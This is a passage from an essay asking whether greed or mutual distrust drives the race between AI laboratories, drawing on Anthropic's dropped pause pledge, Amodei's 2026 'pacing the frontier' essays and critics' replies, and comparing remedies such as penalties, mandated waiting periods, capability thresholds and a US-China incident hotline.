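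The same arithmetic can roughly show how much curing greed would help. If greed affected only one of the ten matters, such as the division of resources, curing it might raise that score from 90 to 100 per cent and the total from 35 to 39 per cent. If greed accounted for half the shortfall in all ten, a cure would raise every score to 95 per cent and the total to about 60 per cent. That would be a large gain, but unselfish people could still be wrong about animals or machines through ignorance.

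### Whether greed drives the race

The race between AI laboratories is the best available test of whether greed causes the danger. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and in 2023 the company promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, a change the newsletter Transformer reported under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Under its new policy, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

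Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. Now he believed that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic could be acting as a conditional cooperator or as a greedy company with a good excuse. Either would refuse to stop alone, and either might welcome a rule that slowed everyone, so the policy alone doesn't reveal the company's motive.

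Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours the second explanation. He writes that the arc of any new technology "bends toward money", and describes a few companies racing to win market share and attract investors. He notes that when Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was leading that race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown would suit whichever company was ahead. Amodei accepts part of this argument, saying that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, and Quartz notes that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

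The history of the laboratories gives more support to the other explanation, that well-meaning rivals would race too. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI as a charity. Anthropic began in much the same way, founded by people who did not trust OpenAI. Each new laboratory was meant partly to protect the world from the earlier ones, but it also gave them another competitor to fear.

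Something similar happened during the Second World War, without any prospect of profit. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, Joseph Rotblat resigned on moral grounds, but almost everyone else kept working.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also make companies more careful. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this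 is a bad trade-off, because a safety-minded laboratory at the front draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as on safety. He also considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

The two explanations are hard to separate because even a laboratory with good intentions needs money. Training a leading model costs so much that a laboratory without investors or paying customers soon falls behind. OpenAI's founders may have had no interest in profit at first, but they set up a profit-making arm within four years because donations could not pay for the computers. Replacing every director with someone unselfish would therefore leave much of the commercial pressure in place.

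### Remedies for profit and for distrust

If profit drives the race between AI laboratories, governments should make recklessness unprofitable, perhaps by taxing the gains from being first or by making companies pay in full for the harm their systems do. Karpf wants regulation that changes what is profitable, with no special role for Amodei. If distrust drives the race, the laboratories need a way to promise restraint and to check that the others keep their promises.

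The example of the two laboratory directors shows where the remedies differ. Each scored one point more by racing, whatever the other did. If that point was profit, a tax that removed it would leave neither director with a reason to race. If a director raced because she distrusted her rival, the tax would change nothing, because she was not racing for the money. A fine worth two points for racing would stop both kinds of director if inspectors could catch them. So a penalty on racing works without anyone having to find out whether the directors are greedy.

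Other remedies could backfire if the diagnosis were wrong. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks companies may need limited exemptions from competition law to cooperate on safety. Such exemptions would give rivals who distrust each other the permission they lack to agree on a pace, but rivals who want profit could use them to form a cartel that keeps prices high and newcomers out.

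Amodei's proposals mostly fit the diagnosis of distrust. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading company with the same access as an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of a dangerous model. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he says self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

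Anthropic's own concessions support him on that point, because the company will accept a short delay alone but a longer one only if its rivals wait too. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, though Amodei said it could grow.

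OpenAI prefers an agreement between laboratories. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan for shared capability thresholds, which no laboratory would cross until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, and that the plan does not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that cheated. Without those details, a laboratory director who distrusts her rivals has no more reason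 to slow down than before.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An American ban would end the race between American companies, whatever their motives, but it would not bind China, which is Amodei's main reason for opposing a halt.

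Rivalry between states is also what the profit motive explains least. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump responded to the September essay by rejecting a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would let each side warn the other about an accident, but not check how fast the other is developing AI.
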